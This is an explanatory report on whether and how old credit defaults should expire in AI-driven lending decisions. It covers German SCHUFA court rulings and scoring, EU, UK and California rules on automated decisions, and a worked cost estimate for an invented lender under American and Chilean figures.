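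Three years is the standard period, but a debtor with an unusually strong interest in deletion can still get a shorter one. Freshfields' *Federal Court of Justice strengthens credit risk management* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, calls the ruling a "clear safe harbour". heise online is more cautious, because the court did not fix a period and sent the case back to Cologne to check for special circumstances. A bureau can therefore automate the standard deletion date, but it needs a person to review exceptional cases.

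Few exceptions seem likely to succeed. The Higher Regional Court in Munich considered one in January 2026. The Bavarian database lists its order under the lower court's name, as LG Landshut's *Speicherfristen, Wirtschaftsauskunfteien, Löschungsanspruch* (2026). A creditor had reported a debt in February 2008, and the debtor paid it in September 2022. He said that he had forgotten it while living abroad and that banks now refused him credit. The judges replied that such refusals are a normal result of an entry. SCHUFA had announced that it would delete the record on 30 September 2025, more than 17 years after the first report. Under the American rule, the debt would have left the file by August 2015, whether or not it had been paid.

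The German rule thus rewards people who pay, while unpaid debts can stay on file for a very long time. But it also treats some people who pay worse than some who never did. A person whose debts a court has discharged loses the entry after six months, while a person who paid a single bill in full but late may keep the entry for three years. The Munich judges defended this difference in an earlier order, OLG München's *Geltendmachung eines Anspruchs auf Löschung von Daten einer Wirtshaftsauskunftei* (2025). They argued that a discharge follows three years of good conduct and leaves the person without old debts, so a lender can judge them by their income, whereas paying one bill doesn't show whether a person has paid the others.

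That order also shows what evidence judges accept for a retention period. SCHUFA submitted a paper by the accounting firm KPMG indicating that keeping paid defaults for three years instead of six months identifies a group ten times as likely to default again. Compared with a two-year limit, the factor was still eight. These ratios seem to compare people who have a paid default with people who have none. They do not measure how much a paid default improves a prediction that already uses the rest of the file. Much of the tenfold gap could disappear in that comparison, as the far smaller gap for expired American bankruptcy flags suggests.

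The Higher Regional Court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg) confirmed in *Löschung von Einträgen bei einer Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025) that the credit bureau SCHUFA may use an entry to calculate a person's basic score until it deletes the entry, and that the entry then automatically drops out of the calculation.

### What deletion is worth in the new SCHUFA score

Since 17 March 2026, people in Germany have been able to work out how much removing a settled default raises their credit score. SCHUFA replaced a score based on about 100 criteria with one based on twelve, and it publishes the points for each criterion. The points add up to a total between 100 and 999. According to SCHUFA, the payment default criterion gives 264 points to a person with no default on file and 100 to a person whose default is settled.

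Suppose Jonas Weber, an invented customer, has 640 points and one settled default. On the day the three years end, his score becomes

640 − 100 + 264 = 804.

The 164 points are about 18 percent of the whole scale, while the average American gain of 9 to 15 points is less than 3 percent of a 550-point scale. This is partly because many Americans in those studies still had other bad entries. A purely additive score also produces the same gain for everyone who loses their last default, whereas Musto found that people with otherwise good files gained far more.

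Some of the penalty can remain in the other criteria. These include the age of the oldest credit card and the number of recent applications for accounts and cards, according to Expatica, a website for foreigners living in Germany. If banks turned Jonas down for years because of his default, he may have no old card and many recent applications. This is the proxy problem again, but here he can see how many points he loses for each proxy.

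Deleting good records can lower a score too. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), collects complaints from people who lost points after switching banks or phone providers. The federation sees a conflict with data protection rules, under which a bureau may not count a contract permanently once it has ended. SCHUFA says it is working on solutions. The cases came from advice centres between March and May 2026. The centres picked out striking ones, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is.

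Many lenders do not use the transparent score yet. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25 percent of the companies that used its older industry scores now use the new one, and SCHUFA expects 50 percent by the end of 2026. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, reports that journalists at NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found other SCHUFA models in use alongside it, including one for mortgages. Deleting an entry removes it from SCHUFA's data for all these models, but outsiders cannot check what the more complex ones infer from the remaining data.

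The law on explaining such scores is still changing. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice sent back to Dresden four cases about SCHUFA's duty to explain its scores. A new section 37a of Germany's data protection act has governed scoring since November 2026. vzbv says it sets requirements for transparency and data use, and asks whether it will cover every external credit score.

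### Cancer diagnoses and credit insurance

Article 14 of the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive requires member states to set a period after which insurers may not use a cancer diagnosis for a policy linked to a credit agreement. The period may not exceed 15 years from the end of treatment. Lenders often want borrowers to insure a loan against death or illness, and insurers have charged cancer survivors more or refused them long after recovery. The directive has applied since 20 November 2026, and Germany's new scoring rules come from the same statute that implements it.

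This rule restricts use, unlike section 605, which restricts reporting. An insurer that already knows about the diagnosis, from its own files or from the customer, still has to ignore it. The rule therefore covers a model's inputs from any source, and any price or score that draws on the diagnosis. It is less clear whether an insurer may still train a pricing model on old diagnoses, because the article does not mention models.

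The directive applies only to credit of up to €100,000 and does not cover mortgages, the loans for which insurance matters most. Some countries go further. Since 2022, France has set the period at five years and included home loans.

Unlike a deadline for forgetting loan defaults, this one raises no worry about moral hazard, because the threat of losing insurance does not make anyone less likely to get cancer. Other customers may still pay a little more if survivors remain riskier to insure.

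### What the AI laws require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that score people's credit or select job applicants as high-risk, but not systems for private tenant screening. Developers of high-risk systems must use training data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. A record of an old default can meet all of these conditions, so the Act does not exclude it.

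The EU AI Act contains one deletion duty that concerns training. Under strict conditions, developers may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, but they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first. The Act's other time limits are minimum retention periods. Developers must keep technical documentation for ten years, and firms must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them until December 2027 at the latest.

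Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens the restrictions on decisions that software makes alone. Firms may make most such decisions if they inform the person, let them challenge the result and provide human review, with tighter limits for sensitive data. The Act sets no expiry date for the data used in these decisions. British law still generally requires firms to keep personal data no longer than they need it. British credit bureaus usually show a default for six years, a period still set by industry practice.

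Starting in January 2027, California's privacy agency requires businesses that use automated systems for decisions on lending, housing or jobs to give notice, explain the decision on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. California's privacy act also has its own version of storage limitation, but it largely exempts data that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already covers. Neither set of rules sets an expiry date for an old default.

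California's civil rights regulations on hiring software, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the data from automated hiring decisions for four years rather than delete it early. This preserves evidence that a rejected applicant can use to test the software for discrimination. Holland & Hart stresses that a software vendor may count as the employer's agent under the regulations.

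## Should AI decision systems face expiry rules, and what would they cost?

None of the new laws on automated decisions sets a date after which software must ignore an old default. People who want such a date argue that old records predict little, that they cause some of the harm they predict, that people change, and that no firm will ignore them unless it has to. Critics reply that hiding records raises prices for reliable people, weakens the reason to repay and pushes firms towards other data. The cost depends mostly on how much a rule changes prices and how strongly borrowers respond. For a hypothetical lender, a rule would waste about 3 cents for each dollar that former defaulters gain if the market worked like American car lending, and about 14 cents with Chilean figures. If the rule also led to 1 percent more defaults, the American figure would be many times higher.

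### Proposals to put a date on data

The legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued in the 2000s that digital data should expire. Schneier's *Teaching Computers How to Forget* describes an early version of the plan, in which a law would have made software delete data by default and every item of data would have carried an expiry-date tag. An online music shop, for example, could have kept purchase records only for a period set by law, unless the customer agreed to a longer one.

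Mayer-Schönberger later proposed letting users choose the expiry date. In a talk quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Should Information Have an Expiration Date?*, he explains that a computer would ask for a date whenever someone saved a file, and delete the file on that date. The user could change the date at any time.

Letting people choose expiry dates suits their own photographs better than a record of default. The lender, who creates that record, would choose a distant date, while the borrower would want the earliest one possible. Only a date set by law could settle the conflict. Reviewers of Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's 2009 book *Delete* also doubted the method. In a review also titled *Delete*, Parsons shares the book's concern about permanent storage but calls its technical solutions "dead wrong". Another review with the same title points out that records managers already use retention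 schedules.

A 2026 proposal deals directly with AI. Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann (2026), in *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice*, propose a "right to remain unfinished", meaning that no record or computer profile should have the final say on who a person is or may become. They support it with four narrower rights:

- Institutions should give older records less weight.
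- People should be able to ask for a new assessment even when the old record is accurate.
- Institutions should regularly redo the inferences they draw from records, such as risk scores.
- Some decisions should stop using a record after a set time, although the record may stay in an archive.

Fenwick and colleagues write about criminal justice, but they warn that a risk label from a court can influence decisions about jobs, housing and credit. They also disagree with Mayer-Schönberger, who told Big Think that people cannot forgive without forgetting. They think an institution can keep a record and still stop holding it against someone.

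Kolpakov, of the Cirrus Institute for AI and Data Governance, describes the European right to be forgotten as a person's authority to decide when their past stops defining them. That is hard to apply to credit, because erasing one person's record may cost other borrowers money. Someone has to weigh both sides, and the person with the record is not well placed to do it.

### The case for expiry, and the best replies

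The claim that old records predict little is nearly true of small medical debts, but a seven-year-old bankruptcy still predicts late payment. Even where the claim holds, a lender can reply that expiry rules are unnecessary because a well-fitted model already gives weak records little weight. Fenwick and colleagues object that a true record can support a false conclusion, as when "this person said X in 2008" is taken to mean "this person believes X today".

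A model can avoid that mistake if it uses the record's age. In the earlier two-state example, someone with no further default is 74 percent likely to be high-risk one year after defaulting and 8 percent likely after ten. A model that uses only a yes-or-no flag gives the same forecast in both cases. This is a good reason to require lenders to include a record's age, but a weaker reason to make them delete the record.

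**Old records cause some of the harm they predict.** The best evidence is Duarte and Fonseca's estimate that, among people with earlier flags, at least 13 percent of the link between scores and default is self-fulfilling. The Swedish gains in employment also suggest this. But most American studies found that removing a flag neither reduced missed payments nor helped many people find work, and Fenwick and colleagues accept that some predictions are not self-fulfilling.

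Deletion could also move this harm to other people. If higher prices cause defaults, raising prices for people who never defaulted should lead some of them to default. Defaults rose slightly among the Chileans whose predicted risk went up, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

Fenwick and colleagues argue that predictive models depend on patterns in past data, whereas rehabilitation depends on noticing when someone departs from the pattern. An expiry date does not detect such departures either, because it gives everyone the same fresh start whether or not they have recovered.

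The best argument for expiry rules is that a record can stop people from showing that they have changed. Someone whom every lender refuses cannot build up a history of repaid loans. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model relies on this point, which justifies giving some people a chance before the evidence on them is good enough for a lender acting alone. The argument is strongest where a flag leads to refusal and weaker where it only raises the price.

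Some scholars believe algorithms make this problem easier to solve, because outsiders can inspect a model's inputs and goals but not a parole board's private reasoning. Fenwick and colleagues agree, arguing that programmers can make a risk label expire on a set date unless someone deliberately renews it, whereas nobody can make a judge stop weighing what she remembers. Expiry works well for a stored label, but a refitted model can still impose part of the same penalty by using other data that correlates with the label.

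**No firm will drop old negative records on its own.** A lender that ignores defaults while its rivals do not will attract the riskiest borrowers. No law requires the early removal of Chapter 13 flags, but Dobbie and colleagues note that all three national bureaus do it, so no lender loses ground to another. This suggests that an industry can agree to drop old records without a law.

Firms withhold information when it suits them. American card companies stopped reporting how much their customers pay, and Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad conclude that forcing them to share it would increase competition. A regulator therefore can't assume that less information in credit files always helps borrowers.

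### The case against expiry, and the best replies

When lenders can see who has defaulted, people who have not can pay less, though the size of this benefit varies greatly. Jansen and colleagues estimate that routine removal of American bankruptcy flags costs each person who has never been bankrupt about $2.90 over a five-year car loan, an amount few voters would notice. The Chilean deletion, by contrast, cut new borrowing by 6.4 percent among the people whose predicted risk rose.

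**The rule hurts people who resemble those it is meant to help.** The most troubling finding from Chile is that poorer people who had always paid lost the most. One response is to show lenders these people's records of on-time payment. *Data for Inclusion* (Vallarino, 2025) simulated this with Uruguay's 2021 household survey. In the simulation, adding such records to a system that reported only defaults reduced borrowing costs and made access to credit more equal.

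The simulation does not show how real lenders would react. Giving lenders more positive data also weakens expiry rules. If a lender can see Marta's years of paid bills, it can again tell her apart from Pablo, whose old default the law has hidden. Marta then gets her lower price back, and Pablo loses part of his fresh start. A government that both hides old defaults and shares more positive data should not expect the full benefit of each policy.

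**Incentives weaken.** Economists have little evidence on this, but it could matter more than anything else in the calculation. In an appendix, Jansen and colleagues ask what would happen if removing flags, instead of keeping them forever, raised bankruptcy filings by 1 percent. That would mean 8,000 more filings a year. They assume that car lenders lose about $3,576 on each one, so the loss to lenders is

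8,000 × $3,576 ≈ $28.6 million.

Including smaller effects, flag removal costs a total of about $29.4 million a year, compared with $0.6 million without the extra filings. Former bankrupts gain only $19 million. If a government accepted a loss of up to ten cents per dollar transferred, then by the same arithmetic about 360 extra filings a year, out of 800,000, would use up that allowance.

The 1 percent is an assumption, and the true effect could be zero. Jansen and colleagues note that only 39.6 percent of bankrupt people know how long a flag lasts. They counted only losses on car loans, although bankruptcy also wipes out card debts. The three-cent estimate is therefore reliable only if expiry has almost no effect on how often people default.

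**Firms will turn to proxies or more intrusive data.** American employers asked for more education and experience after states banned credit checks. A lender that can't see old defaults likewise has more reason to buy location data or study bank statements. But lenders have reason to buy any data that improves their forecasts even if defaults never expire, so an expiry rule makes such data more valuable without creating the demand for it. How much the rule achieves still depends on how it treats proxies.

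Chicago Booth's *Financial Data Privacy Could Help Fight Poverty* suggests that limits on lenders' data may redistribute money more efficiently than a minimum wage or rent control, which distort markets more. The comparison leaves out any effect on defaults. In Jansen and colleagues' model, cash payments would help former bankrupts without waste, so expiry is attractive only if governments cannot or will not make such payments.

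### Six ways to write the rule

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off on inputs | Easy to automate and check | Proxies can restore the penalty |
| Weight that fades with age | No sudden jump on one date | Changes little if it fades too slowly |
| Expiry after a clean spell | Keeps a reason to repay | One small slip can revive an old default |
| Ban on reconstructing deleted records | Protects the benefit of deletion | Testers need the old records |
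| Limit on reuse in other kinds of decision | Cheap where the record is irrelevant | Can hide good news as well as bad |
| Duty to show that the record still adds accuracy | Adapts to each kind of record | Large firms can pass with trivial gains |

**A hard cut-off** is the rule credit bureaus already follow. Software can apply it by comparing two dates, and an auditor can check the result. Even so, firms often fail at deletion. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that European regulators issue a penalty over this right every nine days, and identifies six long-standing practices in data systems that make the right hard to honour. The number of penalties does not show what share of firms comply.

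**A fading weight** avoids a jump that borrowers might wait for. *FSFM* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents in which the chance of retrieving a memory falls over time as

retention(t) = e^(−λt),

where λ sets the speed and t is the time since something last reinforced the memory. This would work badly for credit. Two identical applicants could get different answers because the system happened to retrieve one default and not the other. If each lookup counted as reinforcement, a default that lenders checked often would never fade.

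A lender could instead calculate one forecast with the default and one without it, then blend them:

forecast = w × (forecast with the default) + (1 − w) × (forecast without it), where w = e^(−λt).

Suppose the two forecasts are 20 and 6.5 percent and λ is 0.29, the speed at which risk fades in the two-state example. After seven years, the weight w on the 20 percent forecast is 0.13 and the blended forecast is 8.3 percent. This method works for any model, including those with no single weight for the default. But a model that already uses the record's age may produce a similar fade, so the fade required by law has to be faster than the actual fade in risk to make a difference.

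**Expiry after a clean spell** removes a default once the person has gone some years without another. In the two-state example, 46 percent of defaulters go five years without a new default, and 17 percent of that group are still high-risk. A rule that removes every default after five years would also remove the old entry for the other 54 percent, but lenders would still see their newer defaults. The two rules therefore give lenders nearly the same information, but they create different incentives, because under the clean-spell rule a new default also keeps the old one on file.

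Requiring a period without new defaults before a flag expires makes repayment more valuable, but it can be harsh if a forgotten phone bill counts as a default. A clean period is also weaker evidence about people whom no lender would serve, because they have little to default on. German bureaus already apply a condition like this, deleting quickly paid debts after 18 months only if the file has no other negative entries.

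**A ban on reconstruction** would stop AI systems from using other data as a proxy for an expired flag. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, argues that privacy law should cover the continuing influence of personal data on AI systems as well as the stored records. To apply this to lending, a regulator must separate forbidden influence from ordinary prediction, but a low card limit may point to money trouble today as well as to an old default.

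One workable test compares the lender's model with the repaired model described earlier, which learns from old defaults but gives every applicant the same neutral value for them. If the lender's model rates former defaulters as riskier than the repaired model does, the difference is a penalty that has come back through proxies, and the regulator can cap it. The test works only if the lender or an auditor is allowed to keep old defaults for this purpose.

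**A limit on reuse** stops a record made for one kind of decision from counting in another. Fenwick and colleagues worry that a court's risk label could become a general judgment that someone is unreliable. Dobbie and colleagues found that a hidden bankruptcy barely predicts who keeps a new job, so stopping employers from using old bankruptcies should do them little harm. A ban on all credit information in hiring is much broader, and Bartik and Nelson found that such bans hurt Black job-seekers. A limit on reuse is safer when it covers old negative records and leaves recent good ones visible.

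**A duty to show added accuracy** would make institutions justify each old record they use. Fenwick and colleagues favor this approach, arguing that defaults tend to persist, so an available record stays in use until someone proves that it should not. The law would have to set a minimum gain in accuracy, because a lender with millions of customers can show that almost any record improves its forecasts by a tiny but statistically significant amount. Few employers have enough workers to test for such a gain.

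The proof must also compare models with and without the record. The figures that persuaded the Munich judges did not include this comparison. Even if the record improves accuracy, that doesn't prove it is harmless, because some of the improvement may come from defaults that the record caused.

### One invented lender, two markets

Northgate, a hypothetical online lender, uses AI to set its interest rates. It has 500,000 customers who each borrow $2,000 for a year, and 60,000 of them have a default more than five years old. A new rule hides those defaults. For simplicity, the estimate assumes that Northgate can't recover the information from proxies, that competition leaves it no profit, and that demand is linear.

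As in the car loan study, former defaulters gain the whole fall in the interest rate on money they would have borrowed anyway and half of it on the extra they borrow. The other half is lost surplus. Northgate's other 440,000 customers cover its losses by paying a higher rate, and a little more surplus is lost because some of them borrow less.

The American version uses Jansen and colleagues' estimates. The rate falls by 0.226 percentage points, borrowing rises by 5.8 percent, and 3.15 cents of surplus are lost for each dollar gained. The Chilean version uses the model by Liberman and colleagues. People who gain from deletion see their rate fall from 6.9 to 3.5 percent and borrow about 25 percent more. People who lose see their rate rise from 2.9 to 3.5 percent and borrow about 5 percent less.

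| | American car loan figures | Chilean figures |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate, old default / none | 1.8% / 1.1% | 6.9% / 2.9% |
| Rise in squared error | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Gain to former defaulters | $279,000 | $4.6 million |
| Gain per former defaulter | $4.65 | $76.50 |
| Cost per other customer | $0.65 | $12 |
| Surplus lost | $8,800 | $650,000 |
| Surplus lost per dollar gained | 3 cents | 14 cents |

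The American default rates are Jansen and colleagues' monthly figures converted to annual rates, while the Chilean rates cover six months. The rise in squared error is the accuracy lost when Northgate forecasts the average default rate for everyone instead of each group's own rate. It is tiny in both markets, even though the Chilean rule costs each of 440,000 people $12 and reduces Northgate's total lending by about 1.6 percent. A lender's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what the rule costs.

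Most of the gap comes from two inputs, how far the interest rate falls and how strongly people respond to a lower rate. The rate falls 15 times as far with the Chilean figures, which explains nearly all of the difference in the gain. The loss per dollar also depends on the response. American car buyers borrowed 5.8 percent more after a tiny fall in price, while Chileans borrowed only a quarter more after the price halved. The next table combines each price change with each response. It shows the surplus lost per dollar that former defaulters gain, counting only the loss on loans to them.

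| Fall in interest rate | Borrowers respond like American car buyers | Borrowers respond like Chileans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.226 points | 2.8 cents | 0.8 cents |
| 3.4 points | 30 cents | 11 cents |

The worst case is a large price change in a market where borrowers respond strongly. Jansen and colleagues calculate that the total loss stays below 21 cents per dollar for more informative records, up to those that move prices eight times as much as a bankruptcy flag.

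Proxies would also change the estimate. Suppose Northgate's other data restore 78 percent of the penalty, as the richer data did in the earlier example. With the Chilean figures, the gain to former defaulters then falls from $4.6 million to about $0.9 million, and the loss per dollar falls to about 3 cents because the rule has much less effect.

Extra defaults would raise the cost. If the rule increased defaults by 1 percent and Northgate lost the whole $2,000 on each extra default, it would lose about $116,000 more with the American figures, or 13 times the surplus lost through pooling. With the Chilean figures, it would lose about $338,000 more, or about half the surplus lost through pooling.

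The Chilean prices are also uncertain, because Liberman and colleagues inferred them from predicted defaults. The median rate on small loans in Chile rose by 5.3 points after the deletion, about nine times the 0.6 points in the model. If Northgate's other customers paid 5.3 points more, it would collect about $44 million from them. It needs only $5.1 million to cover its losses on former defaulters, so the rest would be profit. The rise in Chile may have had other causes, but a regulator can't rely on a model to predict prices.

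### What to measure before setting a date

A regulator can estimate the effects of an expiry rule before adopting one. Liberman and colleagues recommend predicting each person's default with and without the record, then identifying the people whose forecasts change most. This shows who would probably gain or lose. The regulator should repeat the exercise for each possible expiry date, because hiding three-year-old defaults affects more people, and riskier ones, than hiding ten-year-old defaults.

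Valuing those gains and losses requires interest rates and loan amounts for each group, before and after a change. Zhang, Yannelis and Jansen note that their method needs little more than this. Credit files often leave out interest rates, so the regulator would have to collect them from lenders. It would also need data on lenders' costs to judge how much of the transfer would come from lenders' profits.

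It should also run the reconstruction test on lenders' models, to see how much of the penalty the proposed rule would leave in place.

The effect of a shorter period on repayment is the hardest to measure, and neither scheduled flag removals nor Sweden's nationwide change can isolate it. A regulator could instead announce a shorter period for new defaults by people born in some months and keep the old period for everyone else. If people knew which rule applied to them, a higher default rate in the first group would measure how much the shorter period weakened the incentive to repay. Following that group until its flags expired would take several years, but a rise in defaults could show up much sooner.
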